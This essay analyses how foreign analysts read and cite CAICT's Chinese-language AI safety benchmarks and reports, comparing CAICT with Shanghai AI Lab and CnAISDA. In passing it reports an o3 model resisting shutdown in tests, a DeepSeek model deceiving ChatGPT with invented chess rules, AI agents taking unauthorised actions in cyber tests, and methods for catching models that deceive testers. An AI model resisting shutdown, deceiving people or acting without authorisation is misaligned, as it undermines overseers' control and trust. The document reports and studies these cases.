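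In January, the benchmark seemed to Ding to be shrinking. He was working from the first half of a set of slides, where the only mention of it he had found concerned hallucination. The full report behind the slides shows that the benchmark was growing. In it, CAICT describes a collection of more than 15,000 test items for coding models, covering nine programming languages, and a few pages later presents version 2.0 of the benchmark. This version has five main dimensions (content, safeguards, applications, scenarios and frontier risks), up from three in the original (legal and ethical red lines, data security, and social ethics).

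CAICT seems to test a different subject in each quarterly update, so anyone who judges the benchmark by a single update will probably think it narrower than it is.

| CAICT's release | Subject | Coverage in English |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | First round, including power-seeking | ChinAI and AI Safety in China, 2024 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | How 16 models resist attacks | ChinAI, mid-2025 |
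| 8 May 2025 | Hallucination | ChinAI, mid-2025 |
| July 2025 | 15 coding models | AI Safety in China, about December 2025; ChinAI, March 2026 |
| February 2026 | Version 2.0, with frontier risks | AI Safety in China, spring 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | AI agents | ChinAI, July 2026 (a short preview) |

By July 2026, Ding was telling readers that the benchmark was "worth following closely".

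### How much the published results reveal

A foreign researcher who finds the coding results can't do much with them, because CAICT anonymised most of what it published. A company that uses one of the 15 models may learn that two of them are high risk, but not which two. Nothing suggests that the nine models from Alibaba are the same nine that got a medium rating, though the matching numbers could lead a reader to guess so.

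Ding quotes CAICT's finding that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. This result is also hard to interpret, because Ding's summary gives neither the starting rate nor the model's name. A 200 per cent increase means the rate tripled, but it could have gone from 1 per cent to 3 or from 20 per cent to 60.

Readers can also mix up two groups of 15 models. The slides that Ding translated in January report hallucination rates above 10 per cent for each of 15 models. Ding doesn't say whether any of these were among the 15 coding models.

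Foreign readers may be similarly confused about the 2026 tests. Ding lists five categories for the round that companies could register for in March, and they include development platforms, smartphones and computing infrastructure. These don't match the five dimensions of version 2.0. CAICT seems to run a product certification scheme alongside its model benchmark, and a reader of the English summary could easily take them for one programme.

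Still, a foreign reader who missed the coding tests altogether would get too reassuring a picture. AI Safety in China reported that the models in CAICT's tests resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7 per cent of the time. The same issue covered PACEbench, a preprint from Shanghai AI Lab and its partners, which found that seven frontier models could handle some simple hacking tasks but couldn't get past real cyber defences. PACEbench concluded that current models didn't yet pose a significant threat. The two findings are compatible, since CAICT measured how often models go along with harmful requests and PACEbench measured how well they can carry out an attack. But CAICT's more worrying result was in a Chinese report, whereas PACEbench was in English on arXiv.

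### Two reports and three page counts

CAICT published two reports with similar names about two months apart, and English accounts of them are easy to confuse. The first came out on 24 November 2025. Ding gives its length as 40 pages and Concordia as 58, but the test results they cite match, so they almost certainly mean the same report, perhaps in two layouts.

The other report is dated January 2026 and has 44 numbered pages. The slides that Ding translated that month summarise it. His English titles for the two reports differ by a single word, and only the January report's title has "governance". The date doesn't help much to tell them apart, because the January report has "2025" in its title. That report also has two title pages, one for a blue book and the other for a research report.

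A researcher who cites "CAICT's 2025 AI safety report" could therefore mean either the November report or the January one. The November report contains the risk ratings and CAICT's ranking of governance priorities. The January report contains version 2.0 of the benchmark and the framework for companies, but not the risk ratings.

The slides also include material that isn't in the January report, such as the hacking tool KawaiiGPT and a chess game from February 2025 in which DeepSeek convinced ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. CAICT called the game Chinese chess, which ChinAI treats as an error.

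### What Ding and Concordia put first

Ding began his summary of the November report by saying that the tests had found high risks but that most of the results were anonymous. He then gave the ratings and his correction. He had read only half the report, and his summary leaves out CAICT's ranking of risks and its comparison of Chinese and foreign tests. It also doesn't mention that the report never discusses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

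Concordia covered all three. In discussing the report, it first noted that CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control over a very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority, and then turned to the coding tests. It didn't mention that most of the results were anonymous, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check them.

Ding's readers would conclude that CAICT runs interesting tests that outsiders can't verify, while Concordia's readers would conclude that it recognises extreme risks but doesn't consider them urgent. Both conclusions are fair, and a policy analyst might need either one.

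CAICT's ranking of AI risks is easy to quote unfairly. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT gives high priority to severe risks that already occur, but offers no examples. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Uses of AI still at the trial stage can get low priority. Loss of control ranks between medium and low only because CAICT thinks it is unlikely soon, and CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. A writer could accurately quote this passage to show either that a Chinese state think tank takes loss of control seriously or that it ranks the risk below chatbot data leaks.

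The silence on weapons of mass destruction surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed the subject in public. Concordia's *Special Edition* says the head of a "major state-affiliated think tank" warned about it at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai in July 2025. This was probably Yu, whom Secrss lists among the speakers.

In its January report, CAICT notes how hard it is to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons, and suggests testing models for hidden abilities in chemistry and biology. So CAICT doesn't avoid the topic when it writes in Chinese, though two passing remarks are much less than a warning from its president in front of foreign guests.

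### Does China take AI safety seriously?

Foreign analysts disagree about this, and they have mostly been reading different documents.

The most optimistic headline, "China cares about the same safety risks as us", appeared in Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Clark was writing about a single report of about 100 pages, in which Shanghai AI Lab tested some 20 Chinese and Western models. Its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The report is good evidence of the lab's concerns, but the headline attributes them to China as a whole.

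Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* is also positive and has a broader basis, a collection of Chinese preprints and papers on the safety of frontier models. It found that Chinese evaluations increasingly covered power-seeking and chemical and biological misuse, whereas earlier work had concentrated on toxicity, bias and forbidden content. It also reported as a weakness that researchers seemed to be doing less work on interpreting the inner workings of frontier models than in other areas. These papers can show what scientists choose to study, but not what the state requires of companies.

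The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, starts from those requirements. In an article from the second half of 2025, its researcher Alex Colville argued that foreign optimists, including Clark, Sheehan and Singer, were imagining a convergence. He relied mainly on the generative AI standards that took effect that November. (He dates them to March 2025, but the market regulator issued them on 25 April.) The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values".

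Colville also looked at a set of sample questions produced partly by a body that had helped draft the standard. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised government policy. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored ones.

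The chatbot test is small, and the sample questions aren't part of the standard. Colville's strongest point is that companies must meet the regulator's standards before they can launch a public chatbot, while signing a pledge about catastrophic risks is voluntary.

CSET reads the same family of standards much as Colville does. It acknowledges that some risks in TC260's February 2024 document are widely recognised abroad, but it describes the draft national standard less evenly. CSET's list of content that "the Communist Party finds objectionable" includes criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, but it also includes bullying, hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which many democracies also restrict. A reader who saw only the label would expect the standard to be almost entirely about political censorship.

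In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest take a middle position. They examine CnAISDA, the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab's work. They find the lab's tests promising and note that it used evaluation software from the British AI Security Institute. But CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments in July 2025, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. They think Chinese leaders put economic growth ahead of frontier safety. In a longer paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they add that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

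| Reading | Main evidence | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Import AI: the same concerns as in the West | One study of about 20 models | A state-backed laboratory |
| Concordia AI: growing work on frontier risks | Preprints and papers | Researchers |
| China Media Project: political control comes first | Standards, sample questions, chatbot answers | Regulators and standards bodies |
| CSET: the standards chiefly control content | Standards, partly in draft | Regulators and standards bodies |
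| AI Frontiers: promising but immature | CnAISDA, company pledges, a laboratory's tests | Expert institutions and companies |

### Which disagreements more reading would settle

Clark and Colville disagree partly because they read different documents. They could both be right about what they read, since a laboratory can study loss of control while regulators concentrate on forbidden content. Each would probably have written a more cautious article after reading the other's sources.

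CAICT's reports contain evidence for both sides, but none of the five readings is based on them. The November report supports the sceptics, since CAICT itself observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values. The January report offers the optimists some evidence. In it, CAICT describes an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in seven of 100 tests, and recommends methods for catching models that deceive their testers. CAICT ends the report by warning that future AI may surpass human intelligence and may not act in humanity's interests. These passages take up perhaps two or three of the 44 pages, and most of the rest is practical advice for companies.

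Clark and Colville can't have read either report, because both wrote before November 2025. But CAICT's first tests, in April 2024, already included power-seeking, and Colville could have compared them with the standards.

More reading might also help settle whether Chinese companies keep their promises, which Elmgren and colleagues call a key indicator. In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of their work under the December 2024 commitments, and a public website set out 43 of their practices, according to CAICT. By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22. Elmgren and colleagues don't mention these disclosures. The accounts are self-reported, though, and CAICT itself recommends testing to verify them.

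Other disagreements are about what a text's authors meant, and no amount of translation would resolve them. Colville and Singer, for example, interpret the December 2024 pledge differently. Singer sees "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers. Colville points out that ten of the 17 signatories also helped to write the standards, and concludes that the companies probably understand "safety" as the Party does.

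They also differ over values. Colville considers political control of information a danger in itself, and he cites a Western list of catastrophic AI risks that includes authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. On that view, safeguards that make a Chinese model reliably refuse to discuss Taiwan also make it less safe. Someone who uses "safety" only for accidents, misuse and loss of control would call the same refusal censorship and treat it as a separate issue. The broad meaning of *anquan* makes the argument harder to follow, but the two would still disagree if both wrote in English.

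Finally, analysts ask for different amounts of proof. Clark was impressed by a thorough study, while Elmgren and colleagues want to see money, staff and kept promises. Their Carnegie paper suggested watching how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that year, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026, as Concordia AI reported. A sceptic could reply that Xi's presence shows how much China cares about AI in general, not how seriously its leaders take frontier safety.

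Recent signs from TC260 are similarly mixed. At the first meeting of its AI safety working group, on 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Four days later, TC260 published priorities that include agent safety and safeguards for models, but also companion-style chatbots and personal data.

Analysts can also visit China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) draw partly on what three of them saw in Shanghai that summer. Visitors can ask about things that no document covers, but at a conference they mostly meet people whose job includes talking to foreigners.

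### How much Chinese readers know about foreign work

Chinese specialists seem to follow foreign AI safety research much more closely than foreigners follow theirs. Of the 41 footnotes in the January 2026 report, 37 cite foreign or English-language sources, with OpenAI and Microsoft accounting for four each. Of the four footnotes that cite Chinese sources, two cite CAICT's own page on the safety commitments and another cites a report that CAICT co-wrote.

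ChinAI found that the slides for the report also cite a paper from CISPA, a German centre for information security research, and a list of the main weaknesses in language models by OWASP, an international software security project. The slides and the report both cite Stanford University's AI Index.

The footnotes make foreign influence look somewhat greater than it is. CAICT describes many Chinese companies' practices and names Chinese laws and policies without footnoting them. At least two of the English arXiv preprints it cites are by teams at Chinese universities. An institution can also cite foreign work on loss of control without giving the problem the same priority as foreign researchers do.

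Some of the reading was also hasty. The web addresses in two footnotes end with a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so someone on the drafting team probably found those sources through ChatGPT. CAICT also misdescribes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, by listing persuasion as one of four risk areas and describing a scale with four levels. Both come from the first version, and OpenAI dropped them in the second. Like Ding with the benchmark, CAICT was well informed but relied on outdated information.

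Chinese scholars can usually read British reports for themselves, while most British researchers have to wait for someone like Concordia to cover Chinese ones. This is a bigger difference than speed, since both Chinese scholars and Concordia can respond quickly. On 4 August 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, and *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) discussed the findings on Tsinghua University's website nine days later. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a commentary from Fudan University, came out in the same month as the report it discusses. Concordia also took nine days to cover version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

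Foreign writing on AI safety also reaches a much wider Chinese public. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Two of them, *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably had more than a million Chinese readers each. By comparison, ChinAI had about 10,000 subscribers on its fourth anniversary.

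These figures exaggerate a real gap. The essays are dramatic and have famous authors, while ChinAI's readers get white papers about testing. It would be fairer to compare Chinese coverage of an American technical standard with American coverage of a TC260 standard. The readership figures are also estimates based on view counts, which don't show whether anyone finished the article.

The fellow classed 85 per cent of the 61 items of Chinese coverage as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they discussed. State-affiliated bodies showed little interest. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The fellow thinks Chinese commentators may still influence officials and AI companies, and cites Sheehan's research on how foreign debates feed into Chinese regulation. The view counts can't show whether that happened with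 these essays.

Chinese readers also get a filtered version of the four essays. All four deal at length with competition between the United States and China, but only 43 per cent of the items mentioned it, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18 per cent. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes such changes mostly to individual writers and editors, partly because the originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China. Chinese readers who know English can therefore find the missing paragraph in a few minutes, while most foreigners cannot check a CAICT report as easily.

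## How visibility affects the recognition of Chinese institutions

Foreigners can recognise a Chinese institution by citing its work, naming it as the counterpart of one of their own institutions, giving its staff seats on international panels, or inviting it to work with them, all of which outsiders can check. An institution can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab, co-wrote an English survey of AI alignment that received 153 citations on Google Scholar in about a year. A Singaporean government agency cites the survey in detail in its framework for generative AI. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which reports all this, describes the lab itself as a less suitable partner for foreign safety institutes because of its close links to the Chinese military.

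### The 2024 list of counterparts

Elmgren and Guest wrote that review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, which published it in October 2024. Britain and the United States had set up their AI safety institutes about a year earlier. China had no official equivalent, so foreign officials who wanted a Chinese counterpart to talk to had to work out whom to approach.

To qualify, a Chinese institution had to do at least one of the three things that the British and American institutes do: technical research (including safety tests), standards work, and cooperation at home or abroad. If these activities made up less than half of its work, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one sign of them, such as several publications. The institution also had to belong to the Chinese government or have close links to it, because Elmgren and Guest thought such bodies had more influence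 on policy and were a more natural match for a foreign government's institute. This requirement ruled out most universities and companies.

The search for institutions began with English-language accounts of Chinese AI governance, which favours institutions that foreigners have already heard of. Searches in Mandarin could also find lesser-known ones.

Elmgren and Guest identified five institutions as most promising. They recommended CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and Shanghai AI Lab for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. For international cooperation, they also recommended an institute at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed developer of large models.

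CAICT made the list even though it publishes in Chinese. Anyone searching in Chinese would easily find it, since by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. Language also had little to do with why other institutions were left off. The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews generative AI products before their public release and could probably stop a dangerous one, but it was left off because it is also the country's main online censor. Two other standards bodies hadn't yet done enough work on safety.

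Language and presentation affected how much the reviewers could say about each institution. They describe Shanghai AI Lab's benchmarks one by one from its English papers. For CAICT they relied on Chinese reports and WeChat posts, and they couldn't be sure what one of its tests measured. An infographic about CAICT's safety benchmark lists a category called 权利诉求, "appeals for rights". This may be a typo for "appeals for power", since the Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) sound identical and differ by one character, and the infographic has two obvious typos elsewhere. Elmgren and Guest thought "rights" more likely, because Chinese legal scholars use the phrase for AI systems that ask humans for rights. ChinAI's translation has "appeal for power". Foreign safety institutes would be much more interested in a test for models that seek power than in one for models that ask for rights,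 and CAICT could clarify which it meant in a sentence.

The list is advice from two researchers, who stress that calling an institution promising doesn't mean they approve of all cooperation with it. The list can't show whether any foreign institute followed the advice.

### How CnAISDA gained recognition

Four months later, China presented CnAISDA in Paris as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. The coalition's main purpose is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues see it as a sign that China is willing to discuss the most advanced AI outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers.

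The coalition structure also spared the government from choosing one of the competing domestic groups, because it had room for the leading institutions. During 2024 several groups seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. Beijing and Shanghai each set up institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

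CnAISDA's official standing is harder to establish. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but can't say which part of the government gave the support. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, as one possibility. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. It has no visible staff or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

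Later descriptions can make CnAISDA's status sound more settled. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to its web page for the 2024 review, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, calling CnAISDA China's "official" counterpart and saying that the review already describes most of CnAISDA's members. Foreign specialists had therefore identified many of the institutions before China grouped them under one name.

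CnAISDA became known abroad very quickly for a body that had published almost no research. It probably helped that it launched in English as the equivalent of bodies that other countries already had. CAICT had been testing AI systems for seven years by then, but had never presented itself abroad in this way.

Membership in CnAISDA gives CAICT a new way to meet foreigners, though others may benefit more. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mainly by raising the standing of its members and the experts behind it. The four experts they profile are Fu, Zeng, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Zeng is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the other three are at Tsinghua. None of the four is from CAICT, TC260 or Shanghai AI Lab.

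### Seats on panels and invitations to joint work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises the scientific evidence on advanced AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua, are among its 24 senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of the writers, and China is one of more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of the advisory panel. The affiliations printed in the report don't include CAICT, TC260 or Shanghai AI Lab. The report credits 18 companies with reviewing drafts, none of them a major Chinese AI developer.

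The writers had access to Chinese sources. One of them, Ng, works for an organisation that follows CAICT and TC260 closely, and another, Singer, has studied hundreds of Chinese documents. If the report makes little use of CAICT's work, that is probably not only because the writers didn't know it existed.

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a separate UN scientific panel on AI. Two are Chinese, according to AI Safety in China. Song Haitao heads an AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and runs a centre for industrial AI linked to a UN agency. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government established. Both serve in a personal capacity.

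These appointments are probably weak evidence of whether foreigners can read an institution's reports, because governments nominate some of the experts and organisers look for people with international reputations. But Ng's place suggests that working in English helps. Concordia AI, a small social enterprise, has a writer on the international report, while CAICT, a ministry's think tank, has none. People who explain Chinese AI safety work in English thus get part of the credit for knowing about it. There are so few Chinese participants, though, that one different appointment would change this conclusion.

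Joint work follows a similar pattern. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists the research exchanges that have survived political tension between the two countries. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since 2019 and keep a joint glossary, last updated in January 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times, and Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted the July 2025 session. Concordia AI has produced research with the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

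The essay mentions CAICT only as a member of CnAISDA. It mentions TC260 only in a proposal that TC260 and the American standards agency each appoint someone to liaise with these dialogues, so that research such as the glossary can feed into standards. The essay, a contest runner-up by a recent graduate, doesn't claim to list every exchange, so CAICT may have foreign partners that the essay doesn't mention.

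### What the International AI Safety Report cites

The reference list of the 2026 report gives a rough measure of how often Chinese institutions are cited. None of the first 452 entries, about a third of the list, names CAICT, TC260, Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI as author or publisher. One entry, for a ByteDance model, has a web address that marks the page as Chinese.

The report cites Chinese work more often when it is in English. At least ten of the entries describe models from Chinese companies: four from DeepSeek, two from Alibaba's Qwen team, and one each from Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance. These citations show that a document's Chinese origin didn't disqualify it, but they don't prove that the report's writers trust Chinese safety research, since a survey of the best AI models could hardly leave these models out.

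Documents were not excluded for being grey literature either. The same entries include FBI warnings about fraud, an assessment by Britain's cybersecurity agency and reports from think tanks such as CSET and RAND. A CAICT white paper is much the same kind of document, but written in Chinese.

The count has serious limits because Bengio and colleagues number their references in the order they use them, and entry 452 falls in the section on cyberattacks. The chapter on risk management, where one would expect to find TC260's framework or the one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, comes later. TC260's count of zero therefore means very little. CAICT's zero means somewhat more, because at least three of these entries are about hallucination, which CAICT has tested, but the report's section on reliability also comes after entry 452.

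Almost nothing can be concluded from Shanghai AI Lab's count of zero, because the entries omit authors' affiliations and, for papers with many authors, give only the first 17 names and the last. One preprint, on fraud that uses AI, lists a "Y. Qiao", who may be Qiao Yu, a leading scientist at Shanghai AI Lab, but a surname and an initial aren't enough to confirm it. A proper count would require opening every paper to record where its authors work, then comparing each institution's citations with the number of relevant documents it had published.

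Even a full count of citations would miss indirect influence. A writer might learn about CAICT's tests from Concordia AI's newsletter, take them into account and cite neither.

### Comparing Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT

Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT are the best pair to compare when judging how much publishing in English affects recognition abroad. Both have state backing, test AI models for safety and belong to CnAISDA, but only the lab usually publishes in English.

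| | Shanghai AI Lab | CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety publications | English papers, open benchmarks | Chinese reports, WeChat posts |
| Government link | Funding from the city of Shanghai, perhaps also from Beijing | Think tank under the industry ministry |
| Main users of its tests | Researchers and developers | Chinese companies |
| Names of tested models | Usually published | Mostly withheld |
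| Recommended in 2024 for | Research, evaluations, international cooperation | Evaluations |
| Role in the dialogues that China Focus describes | Co-host in July 2025 | None mentioned |
| Affiliation listed in the 2026 international report | No | No |

The lab has somewhat more recognition, mainly as a partner. In 2024, Elmgren and Guest had seen few examples of such work, but they recommended the lab for international cooperation because its senior staff attended international meetings and it seemed to want more contact. It co-hosted an international dialogue the following year.

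English may have helped, but so may several other differences in the table. The lab does research that other researchers can build on. One of its benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, measures a weakness in models that accept pictures. These models are more likely to answer a dangerous question, such as how to make a bomb, if the user adds a related image. A developer in California could check a product for that weakness immediately. CAICT's benchmark had about 400,000 questions in Chinese in 2024, and a foreign developer would have less use for them even with an English manual.

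The lab also works on subjects that suit foreign safety institutes. Its SALAD-Bench covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and PsySafe tested systems that used American models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, was a researcher at IBM for many years. With staff like him, the lab would probably have foreign contacts whatever language it published in.

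Comparing the lab's English work with its Chinese work removes some of these differences. The lab helped to write a guide to testing the safety of models that handle text and images. Elmgren and Guest wrote several pages about the lab's English benchmarks but could find little about this guide beyond the names of the organisations that drafted it, which included a police research institute and a SenseTime subsidiary. Two related documents, on evaluating generative AI and protecting personal information, seemed to have no description online.

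This makes it unlikely that the lab's reputation alone brings attention to everything it does. But it doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Chinese documents were also hard to find in Chinese, and translation can't help with unpublished texts.

### Political exclusion and state ties

Politics explains some missing partnerships better than language does. BAAI is well known abroad. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have spoken at its conferences, and it helps organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But the US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues expect this to complicate contact with CnAISDA, of which BAAI is a member. They also point to proposed American laws against joint AI research with China.

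Other governments have been more open. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. China doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, though in 2024 the American commerce secretary implied that individual Chinese scientists might attend its first meeting. Translating every CAICT report into English would be unlikely to change such decisions. But researchers don't need a government's permission to cite the reports, so political exclusion doesn't explain missing citations well.

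Ties to the state can count for or against an institution. The China Focus essay argues that Western researchers can't easily tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent opinion or the government's, and it gives CAICT as an example of an agency close to the state. This is plausible, but the essay offers no survey or interviews to support it. Elmgren and Guest, by contrast, listed only institutions with a government link. CAICT's state ties might deter a university researcher looking for a co-author, but they would make a foreign government's institute want to meet it.

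State ties also can't easily explain why Shanghai AI Lab has more foreign partners than CAICT, since both depend on government money. The lab even shares some staff with SenseTime, which the US government has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. CAICT's place under a ministry may make a difference, but that effect can't be measured from this comparison.

Some foreigners may be prejudiced against Chinese research. A general refusal to cite it seems unlikely, because ETO's Almanac shows that Chinese AI safety articles become highly cited almost as often as American ones, although it doesn't show who cites them. A fairer test would be to give foreign specialists the same report with and without the Chinese institution's name and ask whether they would use it.

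### CAICT's own choices

CAICT tends to withhold the names of the models it tests. This probably reduces its citations in any language, because a finding about an unnamed model is of little use in a scientific review. Translating the results into English wouldn't make them easier to check. CAICT may have good reasons for anonymity, since companies might not volunteer for tests that could embarrass them.

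Limited visibility could become a bigger problem if China wants other countries to accept its test results. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group, in March 2026, Zhou Bowen proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluations, AI Safety in China reports. Before accepting a certificate, a foreign regulator would presumably want to know which models Chinese testers had examined and how.

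The quality of CAICT's work is harder to assess. The typos in its infographic don't inspire confidence, but they don't show how well it runs its tests. Recognition isn't a reliable measure of quality either. OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Lab's ranking platform, is widely used partly because it brings together tests that others designed, such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that the lab designs better tests than CAICT.

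CAICT may also have little to gain from foreign recognition, since the Chinese companies and officials it serves are unlikely to care how often foreign reports cite it. It does take an interest in the outside world, though. Its 2023 blue paper on large models recommends that experts from different countries develop testing methods together. In 2024 it joined Concordia AI in collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced AI. More recently, CAICT researchers worked with two Chinese universities to disclose and fix a security flaw in OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Foreign users could benefit from the fix without reading anything CAICT has written.

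The use of Chinese, the anonymous results and CAICT's focus on domestic readers together seem enough to explain why foreigners seldom cite CAICT's work. These factors are hard to separate because they probably all arise from CAICT's writing for people who read Chinese and may already know which models it tested. CAICT could separate the effects of language and anonymity with little effort by publishing one quarter's results in English without the models' names, and the next quarter's in English with the names of companies that agree. If foreign citations rose only after the second release, anonymity would be the more likely obstacle.
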